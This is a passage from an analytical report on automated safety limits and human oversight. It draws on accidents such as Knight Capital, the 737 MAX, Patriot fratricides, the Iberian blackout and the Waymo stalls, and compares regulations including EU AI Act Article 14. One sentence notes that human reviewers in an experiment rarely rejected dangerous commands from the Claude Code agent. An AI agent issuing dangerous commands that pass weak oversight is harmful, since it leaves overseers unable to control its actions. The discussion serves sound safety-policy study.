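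From 8:01 that morning, an internal system sent staff 97 emails that mentioned the error, but Knight had not designed these messages as alerts and nobody acted on them. In the 45 minutes after trading opened at 9:30, Knight's system turned 212 customer orders into more than 4 million trades in 154 stocks. The firm was left with about $3.5 billion of unwanted purchases and $3.15 billion of unwanted sales, and lost more than $460 million.

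Knight had a $2 million limit on the account where these positions collected, but no software enforced it. The positions grew by an average of about $2.5 million a second, so an automatic limit could have stopped the trading almost at once.

People worked on the fault throughout the 45 minutes and made it worse. They removed the new software from the seven servers where it was working properly, which activated the old function there too. Someone with a rehearsed instruction to disconnect the system would probably have saved most of the money, even without understanding the fault.

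### Circuit breakers in the markets

Exchanges have their own automatic limits, but these usually respond to prices, so they can miss a firm that is building up a ruinous position. These limits have worked well in some crises and badly in others.

On 6 May 2010, US share prices fell and recovered within minutes. According to the joint report of the US securities and futures regulators, a safeguard at the Chicago Mercantile Exchange paused trading in a major stock-index future for five seconds at 2:45:28 p.m. Prices steadied when trading resumed and soon began to recover. No person could have assessed the market in five seconds, but the pause gave other traders' software time to place orders. Many individual shares had no such pause. Exchanges later cancelled more than 20,000 trades in over 300 securities, made at prices at least 60 percent away from those shortly before.

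Regulators then introduced price limits for individual securities. On 24 August 2015 these limits caused almost 1,300 halts in 471 shares and funds, according to the US securities regulator's staff. Each limit worked as written, but traders value a fund by the shares it holds, so halts in the shares made the fund harder to price. Halts in the fund also prevented trades that would have corrected its price.

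A limit can also change the behaviour it is meant to contain. In January 2016 China introduced a rule that paused trading for 15 minutes after a 5 percent fall and closed the market for the day after 7 percent. The market closed early on two of the first four trading days. The regulator suspended the rule and acknowledged a "magnet effect", in which investors hurry to sell before trading stops. The US thresholds are further apart, at 7, 13 and 20 percent. In March 2020 the US market reached the first threshold on four days but did not reach the second on any of them. This is consistent with wider spacing working better, but the two markets differed in many other ways.

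### One sensor in the 737 MAX

Boeing's 737 MAX had a function called MCAS that pushed the nose down when the wing met the air at too steep an angle. MCAS took that angle from one of the aircraft's two sensors. On 29 October 2018, the sensor it used on a Lion Air flight from Jakarta read 21 degrees too high. The 2019 final report by Indonesia's transport safety committee describes how MCAS repeatedly pushed the nose down and the captain countered it more than 20 times. The aircraft crashed less than 12 minutes after take-off, killing 189 people. On 10 March 2019, an Ethiopian Airlines 737 MAX crashed in a similar way six minutes after take-off, killing 157.

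Each MCAS command could move the horizontal part of the tail by up to 2.5 degrees. After a pilot corrected the movement, MCAS waited five seconds and could then act again. The design therefore limited each command but not their total. If MCAS moves the tail by 2.5 degrees and the pilot moves it back by 2, half a degree remains. Eight rounds add up to 4 degrees.

Comparing the two angle-of-attack sensors would have exposed the error. On the Ethiopian flight, one sensor read about 75 degrees and the other about 15. Boeing's revised software compares the two readings and does not activate MCAS if they differ by 5.5 degrees or more.

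The day before the first crash, another Lion Air crew overcame MCAS in the same aircraft. The captain switched off the electric motor that moved the tail and flew on to Jakarta, with an off-duty pilot also in the cockpit. The next crew did not switch off the motor. The Ethiopian crew did, but couldn't move the tail by hand. They appear to have turned the motor back on, and MCAS acted again.

Boeing had assumed that pilots would recognise and counter a fault within seconds. The US National Transportation Safety Board found in 2019 that Boeing's simulator tests of this assumption had left out the other alarms that a faulty sensor would set off. A Boeing test pilot had taken more than 10 seconds to respond in a simulator, according to a 2020 report by a US House of Representatives committee.

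The slow loop had a chance to work between the crashes. According to the same committee, the US aviation regulator estimated in December 2018 that without a fix, the fleet could have about 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime. The regulator had told pilots how to respond to the fault and let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing revised the software. The second crash came three months after the estimate.

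### Patriot batteries in Iraq

The Patriot is an American air-defence system whose software tracks and classifies objects and can fire automatically. On 23 March 2003, three days into the invasion of Iraq, a battery in Kuwait shot down a British Tornado that was returning to base, killing both crew members. On 2 April, Patriot missiles shot down a US Navy F/A-18, killing the pilot.

The British inquiry into the Tornado found that the software had classified the aircraft as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radar. The classification criteria were broad because they covered many such missiles worldwide, rather than just those Iraq might have. The Tornado's identification signal had also failed. The rules allowed the battery's crew to fire in self-defence, and they had about a minute to decide.

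The US Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, concluded in 2005 that the Patriot's largely automatic operation suited heavy missile attacks. In Iraq, the batteries engaged nine ballistic missiles while friendly aircraft made about 41,000 flights. If the software mistook one flight in 10,000 for a missile, that many flights would produce about four false alarms. With 900 real missiles, fewer than one in 200 missile alarms would be false, and firing at once might be sensible. With only nine, as in Iraq, almost a third would be false. The software's error rate is the same in both cases, so only a review of the policy against current conditions would reveal the problem.

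A person in the loop ordered the shot that brought down the Tornado. The inquiry found that if the battery's crew had waited, the software would probably have reclassified the aircraft as its path changed. The crew was poorly equipped to question the classification because the battery's communications equipment had not arrived and their training had not focused on recognising false alarms. In the F/A-18 case, according to Paul Scharre's book *Army of None* (2018), an officer ordered the launchers to be made ready without intending to fire, but the system was in automatic mode and fired. The Defense Science Board recommended more operator involvement, supported by new displays and training. Adding a person who could see only the software's classification would have helped much less.

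### Voltage limits in the Iberian blackout

The blackout of 28 April 2025 began with voltages that were too high. Grid voltage depends largely on *reactive power*, which flows back and forth without doing useful work. A surplus of reactive power raises the voltage. Generators can absorb some of the surplus, and so can *shunt reactors*, which are large coils that operators connect when needed.

Power Magazine's *Anatomy of a Blackout* summarises the sequence of events described in the final report, which a panel of 49 European grid experts and regulators published in March 2026.

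| Time | Event |
| --- | --- |
| 12:03–12:22 | Power oscillates in two episodes. Operators cut exports and reconnect lines, which calms the oscillations but raises the voltage |
| From 12:32:00 | Large renewable plants reduce their output by about 500 MW |
| 12:32:57 | A transformer near Granada disconnects, removing 355 MW |
| 12:33:16 | 727 MW disconnects near Badajoz |
| 12:33:17–12:33:18 | Another 928 MW disconnects in several provinces |
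| 12:33:19 | Spain and Portugal begin to lose synchronism with the rest of Europe |
| 12:33:24 | The last link to France disconnects |

Most Spanish renewable plants ran at a *fixed power factor*, meaning they absorbed reactive power in proportion to their output, whatever the voltage. *The Iberian Blackout* (Albustami and Taha, 2025) calculates that a plant with a typical setting absorbs about 0.2 Mvar of reactive power for each MW of output. The 500 MW reduction therefore removed about 100 Mvar of absorption just as the voltage was rising. Each plant that disconnected removed more, which raised the voltage at neighbouring plants.

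Spain's voltage limits left almost no safety margin. Most of Europe keeps its 400-kilovolt lines below 420 kV, but a Spanish rule from 1998 allowed up to 435 kV. Plants had to stay connected only up to 435 or 440 kV, depending on their age, so the grid could be within its limit and at most 5 kV below the voltage at which they were allowed to disconnect. Some plants were set to disconnect at voltages below the required level, and others disconnected instantly when a short delay would have let a brief spike pass. According to Digital Substation, at least ten disconnections broke the applicable requirements.

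A lower operating limit might not have prevented the first disconnection. The voltage on the 400-kilovolt side of the Granada transformer was 417.9 kV, within even the stricter European limit. The relay that tripped was probably responding to a higher voltage on the other side of the transformer. Grid operators often can't see voltages on that side, so they can keep the grid within its own limit while a plant is about to exceed a different one.

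Europe's first blackout caused by overvoltage began in Spain, but the official definition of a voltage violation also required too long an excess to cover what happened there. The voltage in Spain was more than 10 percent above normal for 16 seconds, according to the part of the panel's report that the blog gruizlegal (2026) reproduces. An excess counts as a violation only after 30 seconds, so Spain had no overvoltage violation under the definition.

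### Operators during the Iberian blackout

That morning, operators took more than a hundred manual switching actions that affected voltage, according to EPRI's *Review of the Iberian Peninsula incident investigation* (2026). In one ten-minute period, they disconnected 17 shunt reactors, connected five lines and twice changed the voltage settings of direct-current links. Software that predicts the consequences of such actions typically runs every five to fifteen minutes, so operators who switch this quickly can move the grid into a state that no software has checked. EPRI, a research institute, did this work for the utilities Iberdrola and Endesa. Both companies' plants were part of the events, which may help explain the review's emphasis on the grid operator's actions.

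Operators had disconnected some shunt reactors because the oscillations temporarily lowered the voltage. When the voltage rose again, only about 58 percent of the reactors' capacity was connected, according to the ENTSO-E expert panel's press presentation, *Expert Panel Final Report* (2026). The rest was available, but operators had to decide to connect each reactor, and switching took time. Albustami and Taha report that the panel concluded manual control was too slow for the final 38 seconds. More operators would not have helped then, but reactors that switched automatically, or plants that adjusted their reactive power to the voltage, might have.

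The emergency plans worked as designed, but they were designed for a shortage of generation, when disconnecting customers supports the grid's frequency. In this case the voltage was already too high, and disconnecting customers can raise it further. The panel's simulations showed that larger reserves of reactive power could have prevented the cascade.

Better prediction might have given people a useful role earlier. Standard calculations had found the grid secure on the morning of the Iberian blackout. Albustami and Taha developed a method that also predicts the voltage at each plant's relay. In 185 simulated events on four test grids, it flagged all 55 that caused further plants to disconnect, and only five that didn't. On a larger grid built to imitate the blackout, it flagged the drop in renewable output in advance, but also flagged 45 of the 73 other events tested. From 46 warnings, an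 operator would learn that the whole grid was fragile. Nobody can prevent that many separate events, so the operator would have to make the grid safer in general. The method also needs good data from each plant. Without the plants' measured output, it could not reach a conclusion for 79 percent of them.

UKERC's *Reflections From the Iberian Blackout* (2026) notes that, before the blackout, the Spanish grid operator already knew that renewable plants should help control voltage and was waiting for regulators to approve the change. A less obvious failure was that the procedure for handling oscillations had not been updated as the grid changed. Operators followed steps that grid companies had agreed in advance, based on years of experience. These steps reduced the oscillations but also raised the voltage, and the grid by then had much less capacity to absorb the increase.

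### Robotaxis in the San Francisco power cut

On 20 December 2025, a fire at a substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco. Waymo (2026) later gave a timeline to California's utilities commission, which regulates robotaxi services. Traffic lights began to go dark around noon, and for several hours the cars treated the affected junctions as four-way stops and crossed them without notable trouble. Sometimes a car sent remote staff a request to confirm that it could proceed, and waited for an answer. At about 5 p.m. the number of requests rose well above normal and answers took longer. Waymo suspended its service at about 5:55 p.m.

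Between noon and 11 p.m., 829 Waymo cars drove in the affected area. They made 1,593 stops of at least two minutes in which a car could not proceed without help. After more than 96 percent of these stops, the car drove on by itself. In the other cases, people had to retrieve the car. Waymo says some of the stops had other causes, such as ordinary congestion.

SFCTA, the county's transportation authority, reports more than 1,500 stalled robotaxis, apparently because it counts each stop as a separate car. It describes the consequences in more detail than Waymo does, saying that cars delayed an ambulance for 40 minutes and blocked firefighters on their way to two fires, one of them at the substation. KTVU's *Waymo faces scrutiny in San Francisco over past failures* reports that city dispatchers called Waymo's emergency hotline 31 times and were on hold for 53 minutes during one call.

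A cautious rule caused the backlog. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) explains that the company introduced the confirmation requests early in its deployment and that they had worked in smaller outages. Its cars crossed more than 7,000 dark junctions that day, so most crossings evidently went well. Philip Koopman, an expert on the safety of self-driving cars, told Fortune (2025) that the problem looked like an "operational management failure" rather than a software failure in the cars.

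A calculation with invented numbers shows how such a rule can fail. Suppose a fleet has 800 cars, each car requests help after every 40 minutes of driving, and staff can answer 25 requests a minute. The cars send about 20 requests a minute, so nobody waits long. In a power cut, each car requests help after every 8 minutes of driving. The fleet would send 100 requests a minute if all the cars kept moving, but staff can still answer only 25. Stopped cars accumulate until only 200 are driving, since 200 cars send 25 requests a minute. The other 600 are stopped, and each waits 24 minutes for an answer. Any fleet that shares a fixed number of staff can fail in this way.

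Whether a person would have helped depends on where that person was. A driver in each car could have crossed a dark junction without asking anyone, and 829 drivers would not have had to wait in one queue. The cars stopped because they were waiting for remote staff, who were the people in the real-time control loop. The cars also depended on a connection that could fail along with the lights. Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) reports that the power cut disrupted mobile networks.

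Waymo's remedy reduces the role of remote staff. In ABC7 News' *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage* (2026), Waymo's director of product management said the company can now tell its whole fleet about a regional outage, so cars at dark junctions "don't even need to reach out to remote assistance". Waymo also gets an alert when requests for remote assistance suddenly increase. More than 30 Waymo cars still got stuck in the parking area for a fireworks show on 4 July 2026, according to KQED, though crowds and parking are a different problem from dark traffic lights.

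### When many units follow one rule

The limits on the plants in Spain, the cars in San Francisco and the securities halted in August 2015 shared a weakness because designers had set them for each unit separately. Disconnecting one plant protects its equipment and stopping one car avoids a dangerous crossing, but when hundreds of units do the same, they change the conditions for all of them.

This can happen in two ways, and each needs a different remedy. One event can affect every unit at once, as the power cut did with the cars, or each unit's response can push the next one over its limit, as in the Spanish cascade. The cars in San Francisco had both problems, since a stopped robotaxi can block another. Stanford CIS, a centre for internet law, points out that clearing such a jam may require moving particular cars first, which is difficult if the operator treats each car as independent.

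Whether a cascade stops depends on how far apart the plants' voltage limits are. Suppose 50 power plants disconnect at limits spread evenly between 440 and 460 kV, about 0.4 kV apart, and each disconnection raises the voltage at the other plants by 0.3 kV. If a disturbance brings the voltage to 441 kV, about ten plants disconnect before the cascade ends. If the limits are spread between 440 and 450 kV instead, they are only about 0.2 kV apart, so each disconnection sets off the next until all 50 plants have disconnected.

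Spreading the settings out requires some plants to tolerate higher voltages. Letting owners choose freely doesn't help if many choose settings that are too low, as happened in Spain. Changing how plants respond to high voltage can work better. In the worst simulated cascades on three of Albustami and Taha's test grids, 11, 4 and 17 plants disconnected. When the plants adjusted their reactive power to the voltage, these numbers fell to 2, 0 and 1. Delaying each disconnection by 0.2 seconds cut the largest cascade from 17 plants to 6 but made little difference on the other grids.

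An operator can also set a limit for the whole fleet, such as a maximum number of cars waiting for help, and stop sending cars into the area once that limit is reached. Waymo's new alert is a step towards this. But its fleet-wide message is another shared rule, so a mistaken message could mislead every car in the region at once.

The mechanism does not explain all five accidents. Every 737 MAX had the same version of MCAS, which made another crash likely, but the sensors failed on different days, so the aircraft crashed separately. The slow loop therefore had more than four months to act between the crashes, whereas the Spanish operators had about a minute and a half.

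### Missing rates and missing successes

Five accidents can't show how often preset limits fail, because investigators choose cases by their consequences. If a protective function prevents 99 accidents and causes one, investigators will write a detailed report on that one and probably nothing on the other 99. Some of the relays that spread the blackout on 28 April 2025 may also have protected equipment that would have taken months to replace.

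Accident reports also leave out near-misses. The Lion Air crew that overcame MCAS became well known only because the same aircraft crashed the next day. If other crews handled similar faults and no crash followed, the reports would understate pilots' ability to handle them.

The causes that investigators identify are also present on days without an accident. EPRI notes that Spain's grid had repeatedly exceeded its voltage limits before the blackout. To estimate how dangerous a small voltage margin is, engineers would need to know on how many days the grid ran with one without collapsing.

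WattClarity's *Final Report released ‘Grid Incident in Spain and Portugal on 28 April* (2026) quotes the expert panel as saying that some plant owners had no fault recordings, so the panel could not establish why their units disconnected. Many events happened so close together that imprecise clocks left their order uncertain. Better recorders would have helped more than a longer investigation to explain the earliest disconnections, which matter most for identifying the cause of a cascade.

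## Who may set the limits and who answers for them

People chose the limits that failed in these accidents. Several industries now have laws or codes on who may choose such limits and whether a person must also be present while the machine acts. These rules are good evidence of what governments accept in place of live control, but much weaker evidence that these replacements are safe.

Five of these rules cover very different machines. Article 14 of the EU's AI Act (2024) concerns human oversight of "high-risk" AI systems, which include some used in power, water and road networks. The International Maritime Organization (IMO), the UN agency for shipping, has a new code for autonomous cargo ships. Rule 15c3-5 of the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) requires brokers to check orders automatically before they reach an exchange. The US defence department's Directive 3000.09 governs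 autonomous weapons. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approves *predetermined change control plans*, which list the changes a manufacturer may later make to a medical device's software.

| | Who writes the limits | Who approves them | Who may change them | What must be logged | Is a live human required? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AI Act | The system's provider | The provider itself for most listed uses; an outside body for some products | The provider; a substantial change needs a new assessment | Events during operation, kept for at least six months | People must be able to oversee and stop the system |
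| IMO code | The company seeking approval | The state where the ship is registered | The company, after a new risk assessment of whatever changed | A complete record, including automated decisions, kept for at least 30 days | A master must be responsible and able to intervene, but may be ashore |
| Rule 15c3-5 | The broker | Nobody in advance; the chief executive certifies the controls each year | The broker | The controls, reviews and certifications | No, but staff must receive immediate reports of trades |
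| Directive 3000.09 | Developers, then commanders for each operation | Senior defence officials, before development and before use | Developers; a major change needs a new review | Auditable methods, data sources and design documents | No, but people must exercise "appropriate" judgement |
| FDA plans | The manufacturer | The FDA | The manufacturer, within the plan | Each change and its test results | Depends on the device |

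None of these rules requires a person to approve every action. The AI Act comes closest with its provision on identifying people remotely, for instance by their faces, which usually requires two people to confirm a match before anyone acts on it.

### Trading limits without a live approver

Rule 15c3-5 is the clearest case of a regulator accepting preset limits in place of a person checking each order. Before the SEC adopted it in 2010, some brokers let customers send unchecked orders straight to an exchange under the broker's name. Brokers must now have automatic controls that reject an order if it would take the customer past a preset credit limit, or if its price or size looks like a mistake.

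The SEC requires "appropriate" thresholds but lets the broker set the numbers. With narrow exceptions, the broker must keep the controls under its direct and exclusive control, so a customer who wants to trade more can't loosen them.

Knight Capital's failure led to the SEC's first case under the rule. The firm paid a $12 million penalty in 2013, less than 3 percent of what it had already lost. The SEC also found the chief executive's certification for 2012 inadequate. The rule did not require anyone outside the firm to check beforehand that Knight's position limit worked, which is a serious weakness when the firm writes its own limits.

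Regulators can tolerate that weakness partly because the harm is mostly financial and exchanges can cancel some trades, as they did in May 2010. The rule is therefore poor evidence that governments would accept the same arrangement for a machine that can kill someone.

### Approving changes in advance

Plans approved by the FDA set limits on the slow loop. A manufacturer normally has to submit a significant software change to the agency for review. Since 2022, US law has explicitly let the FDA instead approve a plan that describes the intended changes, how the manufacturer will develop and test them, and their benefits and risks. The manufacturer can then make those changes without a new submission.

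The protection depends on how strict the tests are. Suppose a plan lets a company retrain software that detects a heart-rhythm disorder if the new version finds at least 90 percent of cases. In a test on 100 cases, it finds 93. The true rate could plausibly be from 86 to 97 percent. The new version passes if the plan only requires a test result of at least 90 percent, but fails if the company must show with 95 percent confidence that the true rate is above 90 percent.

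The plan also has to specify which version each update is compared with. If each update is allowed to be one percentage point worse than the last, ten updates could lower detection by ten points. Comparing every update with the version that the FDA originally reviewed would prevent this.

The AI Act has a similar provision for systems that continue to learn. A change does not count as a substantial modification if the provider determined it in advance and documented it at the first assessment. In both cases, people approve a range of versions that do not exist yet, so they need to judge the rules for changing a system as carefully as the system itself.

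### The operational envelope in shipping

Under the IMO's *International Code of Safety for Maritime Autonomous Surface Ships (MASS Code)*, a company should define an *operational envelope* for each ship. This is broader than a safety envelope. It includes operating conditions, such as weather, traffic and radio coverage, and how work is divided between people and software. If the ship leaves the envelope, it should enter a fallback state that the company has defined and can test.

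The operational envelope grew out of the operational design domain for automated cars. Fjørtoft and Rødseth, in *Using the operational envelope to make autonomous ships safer*, describe it as a set of pairs, each combining a ship state with an event that can happen in that state. For each pair, designers decide whether the software acts alone, a person takes charge, or the software tries first with a person in reserve. They then compare the *maximum response time*, which is the longest an operator may need to understand the situation and respond correctly, with the *response deadline*, which is the shortest time the software might have before it must start a fallback procedure.

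A ship travelling at 15 knots would reach a drifting boat two nautical miles ahead in eight minutes. It must begin to turn three minutes before that, so the deadline for an operator to respond is five minutes. Fjørtoft and Rødseth suggest allowing up to two minutes for an operator at a control centre who is busy with other work, and up to ten for someone who may be asleep. Only the operator at the centre could therefore handle the drifting boat. If the boat is instead approaching at 15 knots, the deadline drops to one minute and the software has to act without either of them.

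The code requires "ample time" for people to take control but gives no figure. Under the code, crew and remote operators should also "always be able and prepared to take over" from the software without risk to the task. The experiments on vigilance and takeover suggest that people would struggle to meet this standard on a ship where they rarely have to intervene. The NUS Centre for International Law's *A new International Code of Safety for Maritime Autonomous Surface Ships* argues that several of the code's principles can't apply in practice, because a ship isn't really autonomous unless people leave the core of its operations. According to the IMO's *Report of the Maritime Safety Committee on Its 111th Session*, Saudi Arabia proposed adding provisions on human-automation interaction, but the committee postponed the subject.

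The rules on changes are stronger. If a control centre approved to operate one ship takes on a second, the authorities may need to review the assumptions behind the approval. A similar review of Waymo's confirmation requests might have exposed the queue for remote staff before the San Francisco power cut. The IMO code also classifies abnormal conditions that affect more than one ship as alarms, which could help operators notice a fleet-wide failure early.

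The code leaves open how much risk is acceptable, because it defines an intolerable risk as one that is neither negligible nor tolerable. The general standard is the safety expected of a conventional ship, and the company and the flag state (the country where the ship is registered) agree on how to measure it.

For now, countries can choose whether to apply the code. The IMO's *New international framework will regulate ships operating with little or no* (2026) says the code took effect on 1 July 2026 and a binding version should follow in 2032. The U.S. Coast Guard's *Adoption of the International Code* (2026) describes a period of data collection before then to find out where the code needs changes. Several delegations told the IMO committee that 2032 was unrealistic and suggested 2036.

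### What Article 14 requires of people

Providers must design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively "during the period in which they are in use", according to the text reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 14 Human Oversight*. Oversight measures must suit the system's risks, autonomy and context, as the European Commission's *Article 14* also explains. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limitations, remain aware of automation bias, override its output and stop it. The organisation that uses the system must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

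Sharma and Pursiainen (2026) point out in *Resilience Meets Autonomy* that the Act does not ban fully automated operation. Oversight measures can include built-in constraints that the system cannot override, so a safety envelope can help a provider comply. An envelope alone probably isn't enough, because the requirement for oversight during use would be hard to meet if people only reviewed the limits once a year. A grid controller that acts in milliseconds might comply if an operator can understand what it is doing and halt it within minutes. No court has ruled on this, because the requirement does not yet apply.

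*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed Article 14. The article will apply from 2 December 2027 to systems that are high-risk because of their use, such as those in critical infrastructure, and from 2 August 2028 to systems that are high-risk because they belong to regulated products. The stated reasons are late technical standards and delays in setting up national authorities. Systems already in use before the relevant date are covered only if their design changes significantly afterwards, although those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030. A company could therefore install a controller in 2026 and run it for years without any duty under Article 14.

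The same regulation narrowed the term "safety component", which helps determine whether a system is high-risk. An AI system has a safety function if its provider intends it to prevent or reduce risks to people or property. Optimising performance or automating a task does not count. On this reading, a safety filter around a learned controller would have a safety function, but the controller itself might not.

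Cars, aircraft and ships largely fall under their own legislation. Industrial machinery now does too, according to *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, Articles 2 and 3*, and the Commission must write the Act's high-risk requirements into the machinery rules. Machine builders should therefore eventually face similar duties under a different law.

Authorities will also have to decide how to test oversight. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) describes methods ranging from simple checklists to expensive experiments on whether the oversight works. The choice of method can change the result. Claude Code would have passed a checklist because people can reject its commands, but testers in Anthropic's experiment rarely rejected a dangerous one.

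According to the Commission's draft guidance, as described in SRD Rechtsanwälte's *High-Risk AI under the EU AI Act*, adding human oversight, such as an approver, doesn't by itself remove a system from the high-risk class, because it changes neither the system's purpose nor its area of use.

### Weapons and meaningful human control

The January 2023 version of Directive 3000.09 requires that weapons let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". A commander can exercise that judgement before the weapon selects a particular target, by choosing the area, the period and the kind of target. The weapon must complete its engagements within those preset limits. If it cannot, it must stop or ask an operator for input.

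Senior officials review most autonomous weapons twice, but the directive exempts some operator-supervised systems that defend bases or vehicles against sudden or massed attacks. The Patriot batteries that shot down friendly aircraft in 2003 were of this general kind. Operators of such systems have little time to consult anyone, so reviewing the systems' limits beforehand would be especially useful.

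Critics of autonomous weapons want a stronger standard, *meaningful human control*. The campaign group Article 36 introduced the term in 2013, and it entered UN discussions the following year. *Human-controllable AI* reports that most governments and experts support the goal but have not agreed on a definition, and that the United States considers the term too subjective.

The philosophers Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven defined meaningful human control more precisely in 2018. The system must respond to the relevant human reasons for and against an action, and its behaviour must be traceable to at least one person who understands the system and accepts moral responsibility for it. A live operator is neither necessary nor sufficient for this. The crew that fired at the British Tornado had the final decision but little ability to question the software's classification. An engineer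 who sets a dose limit and understands its effects may have more meaningful control over an insulin pump than that crew had over its missile.

Preset limits are weakest when something nobody anticipated becomes relevant to the decision. If a soldier begins to surrender, for example, there is a strong reason not to fire, but a limit based on area and time doesn't account for it. Advocates of human presence therefore argue that some decisions need a person who can consider the particular case.

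Sources disagree about which decisions software may make alone. *Human-controllable AI* would give software full autonomy over low-risk routine tasks and only a supporting role in high-risk ones, including surgery and weapons. This rule ignores how quickly a decision must be made, and would rule out Auto GCAS, the F-16's automatic ground collision avoidance system. Sharma and Pursiainen do consider response time. They accept full automation for stabilising a grid within milliseconds, but want human approval before operators restore or reconfigure the service. They also want people to define the goals, limits and escalation thresholds in a crisis. That seems too late for the grid, because the automatic controls act first and need limits before then.

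Part of the dispute is about what the human is there to do. In *Humans in the Loop* (2023), the law professors Rebecca Crootof, Margot Kaminski and Nicholson Price distinguish nine roles, including correcting errors, justifying decisions, protecting the dignity of those affected and taking responsibility. Experiments can show whether a person corrects errors, but they can't settle the objection that letting a machine decide to kill someone violates human dignity, however accurate the machine is. Crootof, Kaminski and Price recommend that lawmakers specify the role they want a person to fill and give that person the means to fill it.

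### The moral crumple zone

A person without those means may serve mainly to take the blame. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls this position a *moral crumple zone* in a 2019 article of that name. Just as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside, the nearest human operator absorbs the blame for a failure, even with little control over it, and protects the technology and its makers.

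In March 2018, a test car operated by Uber hit and killed a woman who was walking a bicycle across a road in Arizona. According to the US National Transportation Safety Board's 2019 report, the software detected the danger 1.2 seconds before impact but delayed braking for one second. Engineers had added this delay to prevent needless manoeuvres after false alarms. The car was travelling at about 19 m/s (68 km/h). If it had braked immediately at 7 m/s², it would have reached the point of impact at less than 30 km/h instead of 63.

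Uber relied on a safety driver to intervene, but the driver had been looking at a phone. Prosecutors found no basis for criminal charges against Uber. The driver later pleaded guilty to endangerment and received three years' probation. The safety board named the driver's inattention in the probable cause, but it also criticised Uber's risk assessment and its failure to guard against driver complacency, which was predictable from research on vigilance.

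At sea, the master could end up in a similar position. The IMO code makes the master responsible for the ship at all times, although the company writes the envelope and the flag state approves it. The master must approve the voyage plan and have a way to override the navigation software. Those powers make the responsibility fairer, but they help little if the fault lies in a limit that the master neither chose nor understands. The code also requires software to be traceable to the organisations that develop and operate it, so investigators would be able to question them too. The IMO committee decided that separate provisions on delegating the master's tasks were unnecessary for now.

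### Liability for a wrong limit

Legislators have to assign responsibility when no person controls a system in real time, because the designer does not automatically become liable. Some have begun to do so. Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 provides for an authorised company to answer for how a self-driving car behaves. While the car drives itself, the person in the driver's seat will be immune from prosecution for most driving offences but will remain responsible for matters such as insurance.

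An EU directive of 2024 treats software as a product and will apply to products that reach the market after 9 December 2026. An injured person must show that the product was defective and caused the damage, but doesn't have to show that the manufacturer was careless. A badly chosen limit could count as a defect, even if a later update introduced it. The logging requirements are important because the injured person may still struggle to prove what the limit did. A ship's record could be lost after 30 days unless somebody preserves it.

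Official approval can also make it harder for injured people to sue. In *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008), the US Supreme Court held that federal approval of the highest-risk medical devices blocks many claims under state law. It is unclear how far this protection would cover a version that a manufacturer created later under a change control plan, without individual FDA review.

### Value choices inside technical parameters

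Uber's one-second delay made rides smoother but put people in the road at greater risk. Few members of the public could have known about it, let alone objected. The exponent in Geisslinger and colleagues' driving planner is just as obscure to the public.

Laws can take some of these choices away from engineers. A German law of 2021 forbids self-driving cars from weighing lives by personal characteristics, such as age or sex, when they can't avoid endangering someone. UN Regulation 157 publishes the minimum following distances for cars, so anyone can challenge them. Rule 15c3-5, by contrast, doesn't require brokers to publish their thresholds.

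*Human-controllable AI* argues that societies, rather than programmers alone, should decide a car's ethical priorities, and that preferences differ between cultures. Consulting people is useful only if they can understand the choice. Hardly anyone can have an informed opinion about the decay rate in a barrier function, but people can compare outcomes, such as one fewer serious injury a year in exchange for a thousand more sudden stops. Engineers could then choose parameters to match the outcome people prefer and publish their calculation.

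Shipping offers a modest example of consultation. The Council of the EU's *Proposed Amendments to chapter 15 (Human Element) of the MASS Code* (2025) contains a draft that Germany, the Netherlands, Spain and Britain submitted with the Nautical Institute and international federations of shipmasters and transport workers. The institute and the federations represent people who would work with the ships or could lose their jobs to them. People who live near a test area had no comparable role. According to the IMO report, it was unclear during the negotiations whether the flag state or the coastal state should issue provisional certificates for tests. The adopted code leaves this to the "Administration", which in IMO conventions means the flag state.

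### Separating limit-setters from operators

An operator who profits from running a machine faster has a reason to loosen its limits. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues, like Manheim, suggest that a regulator could set the limits instead. Rule 15c3-5 already separates the broker who controls the limits from the customer who places the orders, except when a broker trades for itself.

The outsider needs to be independent in practice. The US aviation regulator had delegated much of the 737 MAX's certification to Boeing employees, and a US House of Representatives committee criticised the resulting conflicts of interest in 2020. Shipowners can also choose where to register their ships, so they could look for a lenient flag state. Under the IMO code, a ship's certificate lapses when it moves to another flag, and the new state must satisfy itself that the ship complies. This check protects against a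 lenient first approval only if the second state is stricter.

The drawback of separation is that outsiders usually know less about the machine. They may also have no reason to relax a needlessly strict limit, since they would share the blame for an accident but not the benefit of better performance. A sensible compromise is for the operator to propose a limit with supporting evidence, and for an independent body to approve it and set an expiry date. The operator could tighten the limit immediately in an emergency but would need approval to loosen it. This rule needs exceptions for limits such as the voltage settings of power plants, where tightening each one can endanger the whole grid.

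### Safeguards for digital twins

Even if an independent body approved a sound limit, the operator could still use a poor model of the machine. The University of Bath's *New Institute for Policy Research policy brief calls for stronger safeguards* (2026) reports proposals from an event on digital twins of buildings and infrastructure. Under its recommendations, governments and standards bodies would set minimum data requirements and clarify who is accountable when a twin is wrong. The strictest rules would apply where an error could kill people or cut off essential services. Owners would remain responsible for safety-critical decisions and regularly check their twins against the real assets.

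These are the views of experts at one event, and nobody has yet tested whether such rules would prevent accidents. The proposed checks are still a sensible response to drift. As a related safeguard, the IMO code lets companies use simulations to test a ship's systems, but not to replace full-scale tests.

Making the owner responsible is harder if a vendor built the twin and keeps its workings secret. The owner can still compare the twin's forecasts with readings from the real asset if the contract gives access to both. These comparisons can show that the twin is wrong, but the owner would need the vendor's help to find out why and correct it.
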